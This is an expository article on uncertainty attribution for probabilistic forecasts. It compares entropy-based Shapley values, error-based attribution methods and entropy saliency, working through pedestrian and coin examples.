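# Explaining the uncertainty of a forecast: how forecast entropy changes under alternative observed histories

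## Probabilistic forecasts, entropy and post hoc explanation

A probabilistic forecasting model takes a record of the past and returns a probability distribution over what may come next. Uncertainty attribution studies which inputs, or which moments in the past, made that distribution wide or narrow. It draws on statistics, information theory and explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable. The subject is young, and most explanation methods deal only with a model's best guess. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) found very little earlier work on explaining the uncertainty of a prediction.

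A point forecast is a single value that represents the best estimate of an outcome, such as tomorrow's temperature (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2024, *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*). A predictive distribution instead spreads probability over all the values the outcome might take.

*Why Did This Model Forecast This Future?* (Raman, Nonnemaker and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) gives an example of what a single predicted value leaves out. Two pedestrians are walking straight towards each other. Each will step aside, but nobody can tell yet to which side. Suppose that in the training data people pass half a metre to the left or half a metre to the right about equally often. The average of those outcomes is a pedestrian who walks straight into the other, which almost never happens. The predictive distribution has two peaks, one on each side. When one of the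 pedestrians veers left, one peak disappears, and the forecast becomes more certain because of what the model observed at that moment.

The observed window is the stretch of past time steps that the model receives. The future window is the fixed stretch of future steps whose forecast someone wants to explain, here the second or two in which the pedestrians pass. The lead time is the time from the end of the observed window to the start of the future window. Raman, Hung and Loog (2022), in the first version of *Why Did This Model Forecast This Future?*, note that the two windows need not touch, since experts often care about behaviour some time after the observation. A model that receives video frames 1 to 30 and forecasts frames 76 to 120 has a lead time of 46 frames. If the observed window moves ten frames forward and the future window stays fixed, the lead time falls to 36 frames.

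### Entropy

Entropy turns "more certain" into a number. For an outcome with a finite list of possibilities, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

The term −ln *p* measures how surprising an outcome of probability *p* would be, and entropy is the average surprise, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates entropy with two coins. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, while a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.056 nats. Tails would be very surprising with the second coin, but it is so rare that it adds little to the average.

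Most forecasts concern continuous quantities such as positions or temperatures. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, reached the continuous case in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) by cutting the continuum into many small regions and letting them shrink. The continuous counterpart of entropy, differential entropy, replaces the sum with an integral over the probability density:

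$$h = -\int p(y)\,\ln p(y)\,dy .$$

For a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution that many forecasting models output, the integral has a simple solution:

$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right),$$

where σ² is the variance and σ the standard deviation. With σ = 1 this gives 1.419 nats, and with σ = 0.5 it gives 0.726. Halving the standard deviation always removes ln 2 = 0.693 nats, whatever the starting point, which is as much uncertainty as one toss of a fair coin.

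The mean does not appear in the formula, so a forecast that moves from "20 degrees, give or take 2" to "30 degrees, give or take 2" has the same entropy even though it now predicts much warmer weather. Whether this is an advantage or a drawback depends on what someone wants explained.

Differential entropy can also be negative, and its sign depends on the unit of measurement. A Gaussian forecast with σ = 0.1 metres has an entropy of −0.884 nats, but the same forecast in millimetres has an entropy of 6.024 nats. Trîmbiţaş (2012), in *Differential Entropy*, interprets entropy as the logarithm of the volume of the region where outcomes typically fall, so a negative value means that the region is small. Zero has no special meaning for differential entropy, unlike for discrete entropy, where it means complete certainty.

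Differences in entropy are more robust. As Raman and colleagues point out, rescaling the outcome adds the same constant to the entropy of every forecast, and shifting it adds nothing. The entropy difference between two forecasts of the same quantity is therefore the same whether both are in metres or both are in millimetres. In the pedestrian case, suppose each hump is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Before anyone veers, the two-humped forecast has an entropy of about −0.191 nats. Afterwards, one hump remains, with an entropy of −0.884 nats. Neither value is very informative alone, but the drop of 0.693 nats is the entropy of an even choice between left and right, which the sidestep has settled.

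All these figures describe one forecast made from one input, and the entropy of such a forecast is called the forecast entropy. Averaging it over all the inputs in a population gives the global conditional entropy. The two are easy to confuse because textbooks write them almost identically, as *H*(*Y* | *x*) and *H*(*Y* | *X*). Koenen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a friend who picks one of the two coins at random and says which it is. The forecast entropy of the toss is 0.693 nats if the friend names the fair coin and 0.056 nats if the friend names the biased one. The global conditional entropy is the average of these, about 0.375 nats, which matches neither case.

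In the example, the chance of heads before the friend speaks is 74.5%, which has an entropy of 0.568 nats. Hearing "biased" lowers the entropy, but hearing "fair" raises it to 0.693. So a perfectly informative observation can make a single forecast less certain, even though information cannot raise entropy on average when the probabilities are correct. An explanation of a single forecast therefore has to allow for inputs that increase uncertainty.

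Entropy compares how spread out two forecasts are. To compare the forecasts themselves, researchers often use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,dy ,$$

with a sum in place of the integral for discrete outcomes. Watson and colleagues interpret it as the extra code length needed, on average, to describe outcomes drawn from *p* with a code designed for *q*. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and swapping *p* and *q* generally changes its value. A coin with a 99% chance of heads and a coin with a 99% chance of tails have exactly the same entropy, yet the KL divergence between them is 4.5 nats.

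### Kinds of uncertainty, and whether to believe them

A forecast can be uncertain because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has learned too little (epistemic uncertainty). Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulate. The boundary between the two depends on how the problem is described. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, notes that measuring additional features can reduce even aleatoric uncertainty, which people often call irreducible. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes a similar point with a coin toss, which counts as chance until someone knows the coin's full physical state and then becomes a matter of knowledge.

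A common way to measure the split is with an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same task. Watson and colleagues take the entropy of the combined forecast as the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the members' forecasts as the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part. If one member gives a 99% chance of left and another a 99% chance of right, their average is 50% for each, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each member's forecast has an entropy of 0.056 nats, so the other 0.637 comes from their disagreement.

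Not everyone would accept that answer. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply these ideas to language-model agents, considers a case where only two candidate models remain, each certain of a different outcome. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if measured as disagreement, but close to zero under a rival set of axioms that ties it to how many models are still plausible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two concepts, which seems right. The entropy of a single model's forecast does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so an explanation of that entropy does not separate them either.

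A model is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches what happens, so that its 90% intervals, for example, contain the outcome about 90% of the time. Calibration is necessary for trust but not enough to make a forecast useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) observes that a model could ignore its input, always output the long-run distribution of outcomes, and still be well calibrated. Its forecast entropy would never change, so there would be nothing to explain. A useful forecast must also be sharp, meaning that it concentrates probability when the input justifies it.

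Current models are reasonably well calibrated, with some serious exceptions. Adler and colleagues tested five time series foundation models, which are large models pretrained on many kinds of series and applied to new ones without retraining. Across six datasets, these models were better calibrated than two established baselines and were not systematically overconfident. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) covers 14 models on 55 dataset configurations and reports some poor calibration. Chronos-2's 90% intervals contained only 77% of outcomes on a Seattle traffic dataset. Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes.

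Part of the contrast comes from averaging. Adler and colleagues pool all forecast steps, so overconfidence at one step can cancel underconfidence at another. When the 2026 study scored each step separately, the measured error rose by 40% on average. Errors can also depend on the value forecast. When the model Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below a level that only 10% should have fallen below. Forecast entropy measures the uncertainty in the model's predicted distribution, which may be wrong, so an explanation can correctly identify why entropy fell even when the model's confidence was mistaken.

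### Post hoc explanation and the Shapley value

A post hoc explanation method works on a model that is already trained. The alternative is an intrinsically interpretable model, whose structure serves as the explanation, such as one that forecasts by adding a trend and a seasonal pattern. Some post hoc methods are model-agnostic, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs. A method is local if it explains one prediction and global if it describes the model's behaviour across a population.

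Many local explanations take the form of a saliency map, which scores each part of an input by its importance. Saliency maps became popular with image classifiers, where they are shown as heat maps over the picture. For a time series, the map is a curve over time steps. Researchers measure importance in different ways. Some cover part of the input and record how the output changes, others compute the gradient of the output with respect to each input, and others plot the activity of neurons inside the model. Raman and colleagues object that such definitions are arbitrary and hard to evaluate. They propose entropy saliency, which scores a past moment by how fast forecast entropy changes as the observed window moves past it.

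Feature attribution, a closely related idea, gives each input feature a signed number for its contribution to a quantity that the model produces. When that quantity measures uncertainty, the result is an uncertainty attribution. Inputs interact, so it is not obvious how much to attribute to each. For example, a pedestrian's gaze may reveal little alone but a great deal when combined with the direction of their feet.

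The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, settles this by averaging over orders. Add the inputs one at a time, record how much the quantity changes when input *j* arrives, and take the mean over every possible order. For *p* inputs forming a set *N*, this gives

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

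Here *v* is the value function, which assigns a number to every subset *S* of the inputs. The term in brackets is the change in value when *j* is added to *S*, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *j*.

Suppose a forecast has two inputs, the direction of a pedestrian's feet and the direction of their gaze, and *v* is the forecast's entropy. In this invented example, the entropy is 1.4 nats with neither input, 1.0 with feet alone, 1.2 with gaze alone and 0.4 with both.

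| Order of arrival | Change due to feet | Change due to gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Feet, then gaze | 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4 | 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 |
| Gaze, then feet | 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8 | 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The two values add up to −1.0, the full drop from 1.4 to 0.4. Shapley values always add up to the total change in *v*, a property called efficiency. They also give equal shares to inputs that play identical roles and nothing to an input that never changes *v*. If two value functions are added together, each input's share of the sum is the sum of its separate shares. No other rule has all four properties.

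The guarantee covers only the division. The analyst must still choose what to divide, which in machine learning is usually the model's expected prediction. Entropy is another option. For a forecast of several steps, so are joint entropy, which measures the uncertainty of the whole sequence, and total correlation, which measures how strongly the steps depend on one another. The analyst must also decide what it means for a model to lack an input, since most trained models cannot run with a gap in their data. Analysts commonly fill the gap with values from other records and average the results. An exact calculation needs *v* for every subset of inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets, so most software estimates the values from a sample.

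## Why explanations of errors and point forecasts leave uncertainty unexplained

An input can strongly affect a forecast without moving its mean. Watson and colleagues give an example with two independent inputs, X and Z, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The outcome Y is normally distributed with mean X and standard deviation Z, so Z changes only the forecast's spread.

Suppose X is 0.8. The usual value function for a Shapley calculation is the model's expected prediction given the inputs known so far. It is 0.5, the average value of X, when neither input is known. Adding X raises it to 0.8, whether or not Z is known, and adding Z never changes it. The calculation therefore attributes the full 0.3 increase to X and none to Z, whatever the value of Z.

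| | Z = 0.1 | Z = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 95% interval | 0.60 to 1.00 | −0.96 to 2.56 |
| Forecast entropy (nats) | −0.884 | 1.314 |
| Attribution to X | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attribution to Z | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who had to act on these two forecasts would treat them very differently, but the explanations are identical.

An obvious fix is to run the same calculation on the predicted standard deviation. This works in the example. When Z is 0.1, Z receives −0.4 (the fall from its average of 0.5) and X receives nothing. The problem is therefore the quantity that most people divide with Shapley values, rather than Shapley values themselves. The fix becomes clumsy for larger forecasts. When Raman and colleagues tried it with several standard attribution tools, they had to compute separate attributions for the mean and standard deviation of every predicted feature at every future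 step. Watson and colleagues instead use entropy as the value function, which gives one number for the whole distribution.

### Explaining the error

Other methods explain how wrong the forecast was. An early example for time series is series saliency, from Pan, Hu and Chen, in *Two Birds with One Stone* (2021). They treat the observed window as an image, with one row per variable and one column per time step. They then make a corrupted copy of it by adding noise or blurring, and mix the copy with the original:

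$$\tilde X = M \odot \hat X + (1-M)\odot X .$$

Here *X* is the original window, *X̂* the corrupted copy, and *M* a mask, meaning a grid of numbers between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. Where the mask is 0 the model receives the original value, and where it is 1 the model receives the corrupted one. The trained model stays fixed while gradient descent adjusts the mask to minimise

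$$-\lVert \hat y - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1\,\ell_m(M) + \lambda_2\,\ell_r(M),$$

where *ŷ* is the forecast from the mixed window and *y* is the value that actually occurred. The first term is the squared error with its sign reversed, so minimising it makes the forecast as bad as possible. The second term penalises large masks, and the third keeps the rows for different variables from duplicating one another. Pan, Hu and Zhu (2020), in *Series Saliency*, an earlier version of the work, describe this as a deletion game: find the smallest deletion that does the most damage to the forecast. The finished mask serves as a heat map. On an air quality dataset it was strongest at steps 20 to 30 of the window, when the carbon monoxide reading was extremely low and the benzene reading was high.

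Shapley values can also divide an error. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, extended their Shapley software to explain a model's loss, which is the penalty it incurs on a record whose outcome is known. Watson and colleagues call this approach LossSHAP. For a probabilistic model the natural penalty is the log loss, and the value function becomes

$$v(S) = -\ln p(y \mid x_S),$$

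where *x_S* stands for the inputs in the subset *S*. This is the surprise at the outcome that occurred, given only those inputs. An input with a negative Shapley value made the outcome less surprising, and an input with a positive one made it more surprising.

A current method of this kind is TempShap, from October 2026. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, divide the error among the individual cells of the observed window, where a cell is one variable at one time step. To remove a cell, they replace it with that variable's average in the training data. For each forecast step, the value of a subset of cells is

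$$v(S) = -(y - \hat y_S)^2 ,$$

where *ŷ_S* is the forecast when only the cells in *S* keep their real values. The signs are the reverse of those above: a positive Shapley value means that the cell reduced the error, and a negative one means that it made the forecast worse. A window of 24 hours and 14 weather variables has 336 cells, and therefore 2³³⁶ subsets. The authors sample random orders of the cells instead, and go through each order both forwards and backwards, which usually reduces the sampling noise.

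TempShap performs well at the task it was designed for. In one synthetic test, only steps 8 to 11 of one variable and steps 16 to 19 of another carried any information about the outcome. TempShap placed the centres of importance at 9.7 and 17.0, close to the true centres of 9.5 and 17.5. It also handles redundant inputs. When two variables were noisy copies of one signal, with a correlation of 0.98, removing either one had a limited effect because the other carried almost the same information. A score based on removing one input at a time therefore assigned the pair only 50% of their joint value, while TempShap assigned them 104%, which is correct to within sampling error.

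On real data, Zhao and colleagues deleted cells in order of importance and measured how quickly accuracy fell. TempShap's ranking beat the one-at-a-time ranking in 26 of 27 runs, but the advantage did not hold when they filled the deleted cells with values inferred from the remaining ones instead of with training averages.

In the case of X and Z, TempShap would give Z zero credit, because Z never changes the point forecast and so never changes its squared error. LossSHAP with the log loss would generally give Z some credit, because the log loss depends on the whole distribution. An explanation of errors can therefore detect an input that sets the spread only if the loss depends on the spread.

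All three methods also use *y*, so nobody can compute them until the outcome is known. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, calling TempShap "a retrospective error attribution". An explanation after the outcome is too late for someone deciding whether to rely on a forecast. In Watson and colleagues' example of online advertising, a person may see an advertisement today and buy the product next week. If the mix of people seeing the advertisement suddenly changes, the company wants to know at once which inputs are making the model's predictions uncertain, but LossSHAP is of little help until the purchases come in.

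### One outcome among several

Waiting for the outcome does not solve everything, because the outcome is only one of those that were possible. In the earlier example, each of the two pedestrians is about equally likely to pass half a metre to the left or right. Suppose a glance to the right is the model's only input and moves its point forecast from 0 to 0.1 metres to the right.

If the pedestrian goes right, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and TempShap's value function gives the glance +0.09. If the pedestrian goes left, the error rises to 0.36, and the glance gets −0.11. The observed window, the model and the forecast are the same in both cases, so the explanation's sign depends on the outcome, which could not have been known when the forecast was made.

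Raman and colleagues make this objection to series saliency. The mask is fitted to one observed window and the one future that followed it, so it cannot show that very similar windows lead to different futures. They also argue that error-based saliency measures which past observations are surprising given a particular future, whereas a forecaster needs to know how uncertain the future is given the past. Pan and colleagues do not describe their method that way, but the objection holds without this reinterpretation because the arithmetic of the glance is enough to support it.

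Averaging over many records removes luck. SAGE, from *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), does this by using the average loss over a whole dataset as its value function. Its Shapley values describe how much each input contributes to the model's overall performance. SAGE is still in use, and the R package *xplainfi* (2026) includes it. But its values are global, so they cannot show why a forecast was more uncertain on Wednesday than on Tuesday. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining individual predictions, therefore places SAGE at the boundary of its subject.

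Log loss can also be averaged over the possible outcomes of a single forecast. The log loss of an outcome is its surprise, so averaging it over all the outcomes the forecast allows, weighted by their forecast probabilities, gives the forecast entropy. Watson and colleagues note the same connection for their value function, which is the LossSHAP payoff averaged over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the known inputs. Entropy can be computed as soon as the forecast is made, because it does not depend on which outcome follows, but it equals the expected log loss only if the forecast is right.

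### What error explanations are for

Defenders of error explanations can reply that these were meant to show where a model goes wrong, which is worth knowing, and not to explain uncertainty. Lundberg and colleagues, for example, predicted how long upcoming hospital procedures would last, using a dataset of 147,000 procedures with 2,185 features. Dividing the deployed model's loss among its features let them identify which features were degrading its performance over time.

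Entropy is badly suited to that task. If a hospital system starts recording a feature incorrectly, the model may keep making narrow forecasts around the wrong values, so its entropy would look normal while its loss rose. TempShap's negative values are useful for the same reason, since they identify observations that made the model's forecasts less accurate, which a forecast alone can't show.

Explanations of errors and explanations of uncertainty will often agree, because uncertain forecasts tend to have larger errors. An input that raises a good model's uncertainty will therefore often be associated with larger losses. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty and loss are often correlated, and they describe explanations of errors as closely related to their own method. The objections above are strong when an error explanation is used to account for a forecast's uncertainty at the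 time it is issued, but they have little force when it is used to audit a model after the outcomes are known.

### Confident and wrong

The more serious reply is that entropy describes only the forecast and may have little to do with what happens. Consider a Gaussian forecast with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Its entropy is −0.884 nats. If the outcome turns out to be 1, the log loss is

$$\tfrac12 \ln\left(2\pi \cdot 0.1^2\right) + \frac{(1-0)^2}{2\cdot 0.1^2} = -1.384 + 50 = 48.6 \text{ nats}.$$

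The outcome is ten standard deviations from the mean, which should practically never happen. The entropy is still −0.884 nats, the same as if the outcome had been exactly 0.

For any Gaussian forecast there is a simple relation between the two quantities. If the outcome lies *k* standard deviations from the mean, then

$$\text{log loss} - \text{entropy} = \frac{k^2 - 1}{2}.$$

When the predicted means and standard deviations are right, *k*² averages 1, so over many forecasts the average loss equals the average entropy. If outcomes are spread twice as widely as the model predicts, *k*² averages 4 and the loss exceeds the entropy by 1.5 nats on average. In the example above, *k*² is 100 and the loss exceeds the entropy by 49.5 nats.

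This can make an accurate explanation misleading. Suppose outcomes always have a standard deviation of 1, and the model predicts this correctly without a certain input. With the input, the model wrongly narrows its forecast to a standard deviation of 0.5 without changing the mean. The forecast entropy falls by 0.693 nats, so an entropy attribution correctly shows that the input reduced the forecast's uncertainty. But the average log loss rises from 1.419 to 2.226 nats, which means the input made the forecast worse. Someone who saw only the entropy attribution might mistake the input for a valuable source of information.

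How much bad calibration matters depends on its form. If a model's distributions are always half as wide as they should be, the model is badly overconfident, but its forecasts still narrow at the right times. Correcting the widths would add ln 2 to the entropy of every forecast, so differences in entropy between observed histories, and any explanation built from those differences, would stay the same.

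Explanations of entropy changes can mislead when a model's overconfidence varies with the input. If a model is well calibrated in ordinary conditions but severely overconfident near a pollution peak, its forecast entropy will drop as the peak approaches, and part of that drop will be spurious. Calibration therefore needs to be checked on records that resemble the history being explained, not just over the whole dataset, and there may be few such records.

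Raman and colleagues accept a version of this point. They argue that if the true distribution of futures were available, the moments at which entropy changes would reflect real predictive relationships in the data. In practice, a trained model supplies the distribution, so the moments reflect what that model has learned. They recommend that experts treat these moments as candidate causes to investigate, and warn that misreading them could lead to prejudice or misdiagnosis, particularly with medical and behavioural data.

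A confident mistake can also be a reason to look at entropy. When a large loss shows that a forecast was both narrow and wrong, an engineer will want to know which observations made it narrow. A breakdown of the forecast's entropy can help identify them.

### What most explanations still explain

Many models now forecast a whole distribution. *Diffusion Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Cai and colleagues, 2025) surveys one fast-growing group. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a possible future remains. Repeating the process yields many different futures. Most new explanation methods, however, still explain a single predicted value.

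*PAX-TS* (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025) makes small changes to the input and records how properties of the point forecast, such as its maximum, mean or trend, respond. The method suits questions like why forecast productivity is so low at 15:00. One of the properties, called variance, measures how much the predicted values vary across time steps, not how uncertain each value is. Kreuzer and colleagues class probabilistic forecasting among the models with a built-in explanation, because confidence intervals show the model's uncertainty. That seems too generous, since an interval doesn't show which observations led to that uncertainty.

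*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, August 2026) attributes each step of a point forecast to earlier time steps. It tests an explanation by replacing the time steps ranked highest with an average value. The explanation passes if this moves the forecast by more than a minimum amount, and by more than replacing random or low-ranked steps does. The method passed this test on 96.3% of forecast steps for a weather dataset, compared with 64.8% for TimeSHAP, an older Shapley method. In the X and Z example, replacing Z with its average leaves the point forecast unchanged, so an explanation that correctly identified Z as the source of the uncertainty would fail the test.

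Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, come closer to the subject because their method is based on information theory. Their model selects a small part of the observed window, about 14% to 20% in the main tests, and forecasts using only that part and general features such as the season and the current level. But they train the model on squared error and judge its explanations by how far the point forecast shifts when they delete or keep the selected values. Their theory uses entropy to measure uncertainty about the future averaged over all windows, which sets a lower limit on the squared error that any such model can achieve. This average does not measure how sure the model is about any particular forecast.

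Few methods explain the uncertainty of a prediction. Watson and colleagues mention an earlier one, CLUE, which is for Bayesian neural networks. It searches for an input as similar as possible to the original but with a less uncertain prediction. The others are the entropy-based Shapley values of Watson and colleagues, which Koenen and colleagues extend to several outcomes at once, and the entropy saliency of Raman and colleagues.

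## Finding the moment when a forecast became certain: entropy saliency

Entropy saliency scores past moments by how fast forecast entropy changes. Raman and colleagues took its formula from a definition of saliency in research on human vision.

### Surprise in an image

A single black pixel on a white page catches the eye before the viewer has decided what to look for. Vision researchers call this preattentive saliency. One explanation is that a spot stands out if its appearance is improbable given the rest of the image. *Information theoretic preattentive saliency* (Loog, 2011) gives a general formula for this kind of saliency.

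Let *x* be a location in the image and φ(*x*) its features, meaning the numbers that describe the image there, such as brightness. If someone picks a location at random with probability density *p_X*, the features at that location also have a density, *p_Φ*. The saliency of *x* is the surprise of its features:

$$-\ln p_\Phi(\phi(x)).$$

Loog calculates *p_Φ* from *p_X* with a change of variables, instead of estimating it from the image, for example by counting how often each brightness occurs.

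The simplest case is a thin strip that gets brighter all the way along. A short piece of length *dx* contains probability *p_X*(*x*) *dx*. The brightness values on that piece span a range of |φ′(*x*)| *dx*, where φ′ is the rate at which brightness changes. That range must contain the same probability as the piece of strip, so

$$p_\Phi(\phi(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|\phi'(x)|}.$$

Where brightness changes quickly, the same probability covers a wider range of values, and each value is rarer.

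Suppose the strip is 10 cm long and every location is equally likely, so the density of locations is 0.1 per centimetre. Brightness rises from 0 to 0.1 over the first 9 cm and from 0.1 to 1 over the last centimetre. On the dim part, the slope is 0.0111 per centimetre, so the density of brightness values is 0.1/0.0111 = 9. On the last centimetre, the slope is 0.9 and the density is 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. The surprise is −2.20 nats on the dim part and 2.20 nats at the bright end, so the bright end is more salient.

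With several features, or a two-dimensional image, the slope becomes a matrix *J*, the Jacobian, which has one row for each feature and one column for each coordinate of the location. The stretching factor is then the square root of a determinant, and the surprise is

$$-\ln p_\Phi(\phi(x)) = -\ln p_X(x) + \tfrac12 \ln\det\left(J^{\top}J\right).$$

The density *p_X* can express a prior belief that some locations deserve more attention than others. Without such a belief it is uniform, and the first term is the same everywhere. Loog needs only the order of the locations, from least to most salient, and that order survives if one drops the constant, the logarithm and the factor of one half. This leaves

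$$S(x) = \det\left(J^{\top}J\right).$$

The calculation is local. It requires the rate at which the features change around *x*, and no statistics from the rest of the image.

Dropping the logarithm changes the spacing of the scores, though the bright end of the strip still ranks first. The surprises of the two parts differ by 4.39 nats, but the score *S* is 0.000123 on the dim part and 0.81 at the bright end, a ratio of 6,561. The height of a peak in *S* therefore does not measure the amount of surprise.

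A special case of the formula was already widely used. Many computer vision programs match images using Harris interest points, which they find by measuring how strongly brightness varies around each location. *The Improbability of Harris Interest Points* (Loog and Lauze, 2010) used the image patch around each location as that location's features and proved that the Harris measure is inversely proportional to the square of the patch's probability density. In the paper's test image, a lone horizontal stroke stood out far more than the dashed vertical lines around it.

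### From image locations to window positions

A bird that flies into a still landscape is salient in the sense used so far, but it may have no bearing on what someone wants to forecast. Raman and colleagues therefore consider an observation surprising, and so salient, if it changes how certain an observer is about what comes next. They treat the forecasting model as the observer.

To apply the formula, they replace the location in the image with the position of the observed window in time. They replace the image features with a single number, the entropy of the model's forecast from that position. The algorithm has four steps:

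1. Choose a future window. An expert might choose the seconds in which one speaker takes over from another, or in which someone leaves a group.
2. Choose the length of the observed window and how far back to look, and place the window at successive positions within that period. In a simulated conversation, for example, Raman and colleagues fixed the future window at frames 183 to 228 and moved a 30-frame observed window one frame at a time through the preceding 100 frames.
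3. Run the trained model at each position and compute the entropy of its forecast for the chosen future window.
4. Compute det(*J*ᵀ*J*) at each position.

The last step sounds harder than it is. The position of the window is one number, *t*, and the forecast entropy is one number, *h*. The Jacobian therefore has a single entry, *dh*/*dt*, and its determinant formula reduces to a square:

$$S(t) = \left(\frac{dh}{dt}\right)^2 .$$

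If the window moves one step at a time, a simple approximation is

$$S_j = (h_j - h_{j-1})^2 ,$$

where *h_j* is the forecast entropy at position *j*. It is convenient to label each position by the last time step in the window, so that the score falls on the newest observation.

The matrix form matters only if an analyst uses several features at once. With two pedestrians, they could compute a separate entropy for each person's path, *h*₁ and *h*₂. The Jacobian would be a column with two entries, and the score would be the sum of the two squared rates of change. This score would detect a moment when one path becomes more certain and the other becomes less certain by the same amount, even though the sum of the two entropies stays the same.

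The method needs one forecast for each position of the window. It requires no further training, no access to the model's internals and no knowledge of what eventually happened. It works with any model that outputs a distribution whose entropy can be calculated or estimated.

### The two pedestrians

Return to the two pedestrians, and let the model forecast how far to the side one of them will be when they pass. This time the distances are larger. While both walk straight ahead, the forecast has two equal peaks, one metre to the left and one metre to the right, each a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres:

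$$p(y) = \tfrac12\,\mathcal N(y;\,-1,\,0.2^2) + \tfrac12\,\mathcal N(y;\,1,\,0.2^2).$$

A single peak has an entropy of

$$\tfrac12\ln\left(2\pi e\cdot 0.2^2\right) = -0.190 \text{ nats}.$$

The two peaks are ten standard deviations apart, so they hardly overlap, and uncertainty about which one the pedestrian will follow adds ln 2 to the entropy of a single peak. The entropy before the pedestrian veers to one side is therefore −0.190 + 0.693 = 0.503 nats. Afterwards, only one peak remains and the entropy is −0.190 nats.

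| Last step in the window | What happens in that step | Forecast entropy (nats) | Change (nats) | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both walk straight | 0.50 | – | – |
| 2 | Both walk straight | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | One pedestrian veers | −0.19 | −0.69 | 0.48 |
| 4 | The pedestrian keeps veering | −0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The first position has no predecessor, but its score would also be zero if the pedestrian had already been walking straight for a while. The only peak is at step 3, when the pedestrian commits to a side. The forecast at step 4 is just as certain, but its score is zero because the new observation did not make the forecast any more certain.

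The published algorithm doesn't specify how to approximate the derivative, and the choice affects the scores. The table compares each position with the one before it. A common alternative takes half the difference between the next position and the previous one. Applied to the same four entropies, it gives scores of 0, 0.12, 0.12 and 0. The peak is then a quarter as high and spread over two steps, one of which comes before the pedestrian has moved. Anyone locating an event to the exact frame therefore needs to know which approximation the software uses.

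### Reading the height of the curve

Squaring removes the sign of the change in entropy. If the entropies came in the opposite order, −0.19, −0.19, 0.50 and 0.50, the third step would again score 0.48, although the forecast became less certain there. This might happen if a third person stepped into the path and made both sides possible again. Raman and colleagues define a salient time step as one that changes the uncertainty in either direction, so the score does what they intended. But most people reading the curve will want to know the direction, and plotting the entropy next to the saliency shows it. Raman and colleagues plot both for their simulated conversation, but only the saliency for recordings of a cocktail party, so a reader cannot tell from that curve whether a glance made the model more or less certain.

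Squaring also favours sudden changes over gradual ones. Suppose a car slows down over 20 steps and the entropy of its forecast path falls by 0.1 nats per step, or 2 nats in all. Each step scores 0.01. Elsewhere in the recording, the entropy drops by 0.2 nats in a single step, which scores 0.04. The highest peak on the curve then marks an event that removed a tenth as much uncertainty as the slow braking did. The unsquared changes add up to the total change in entropy between the first position and the last, but their squares do not.

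Random error in the entropy makes this worse. If each entropy estimate has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the squared difference between two neighbouring estimates averages 2σ² even when the true entropy is constant. With σ = 0.1 nats, that is 0.02, twice the score of each step in the slow braking. Signed differences are just as noisy, but their positive and negative errors tend to cancel, so a steady decline remains visible over a long enough stretch.

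None of this matters much for a forecast that changes abruptly, as in the pedestrian example. The method is best suited to finding abrupt changes. For slow changes, the entropy curve is more informative than its squared slope.

### When entropy returns to an earlier value

The definition of saliency does not match the formula. The definition ranks positions by how rare their feature values are. In the pedestrian table, two of the four positions have an entropy of 0.50 and the other two have −0.19. The two values are equally common, so all four positions are equally surprising by the definition, but the formula singles out the third.

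One can defend the formula by imagining the window moving continuously. The entropy would then pass very quickly through every value between 0.50 and −0.19. A value such as 0.2 would be rare because it occurs only for an instant, while one peak is shrinking. On this reading, the surprising event is catching the forecast partway through its change.

That defence works only if the entropy never returns to a value it has had before. The change of variables on the strip assumed that brightness kept rising, so that each brightness belonged to one location. If several times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on share the same entropy *h*, the density at *h* has a contribution from each of them:

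$$p_H(h) = \sum_i \frac{p_T(t_i)}{|h'(t_i)|},$$

where *p_T* is the density over window positions. The surprise at one moment then depends on every other moment with the same entropy, and a local calculation cannot provide it.

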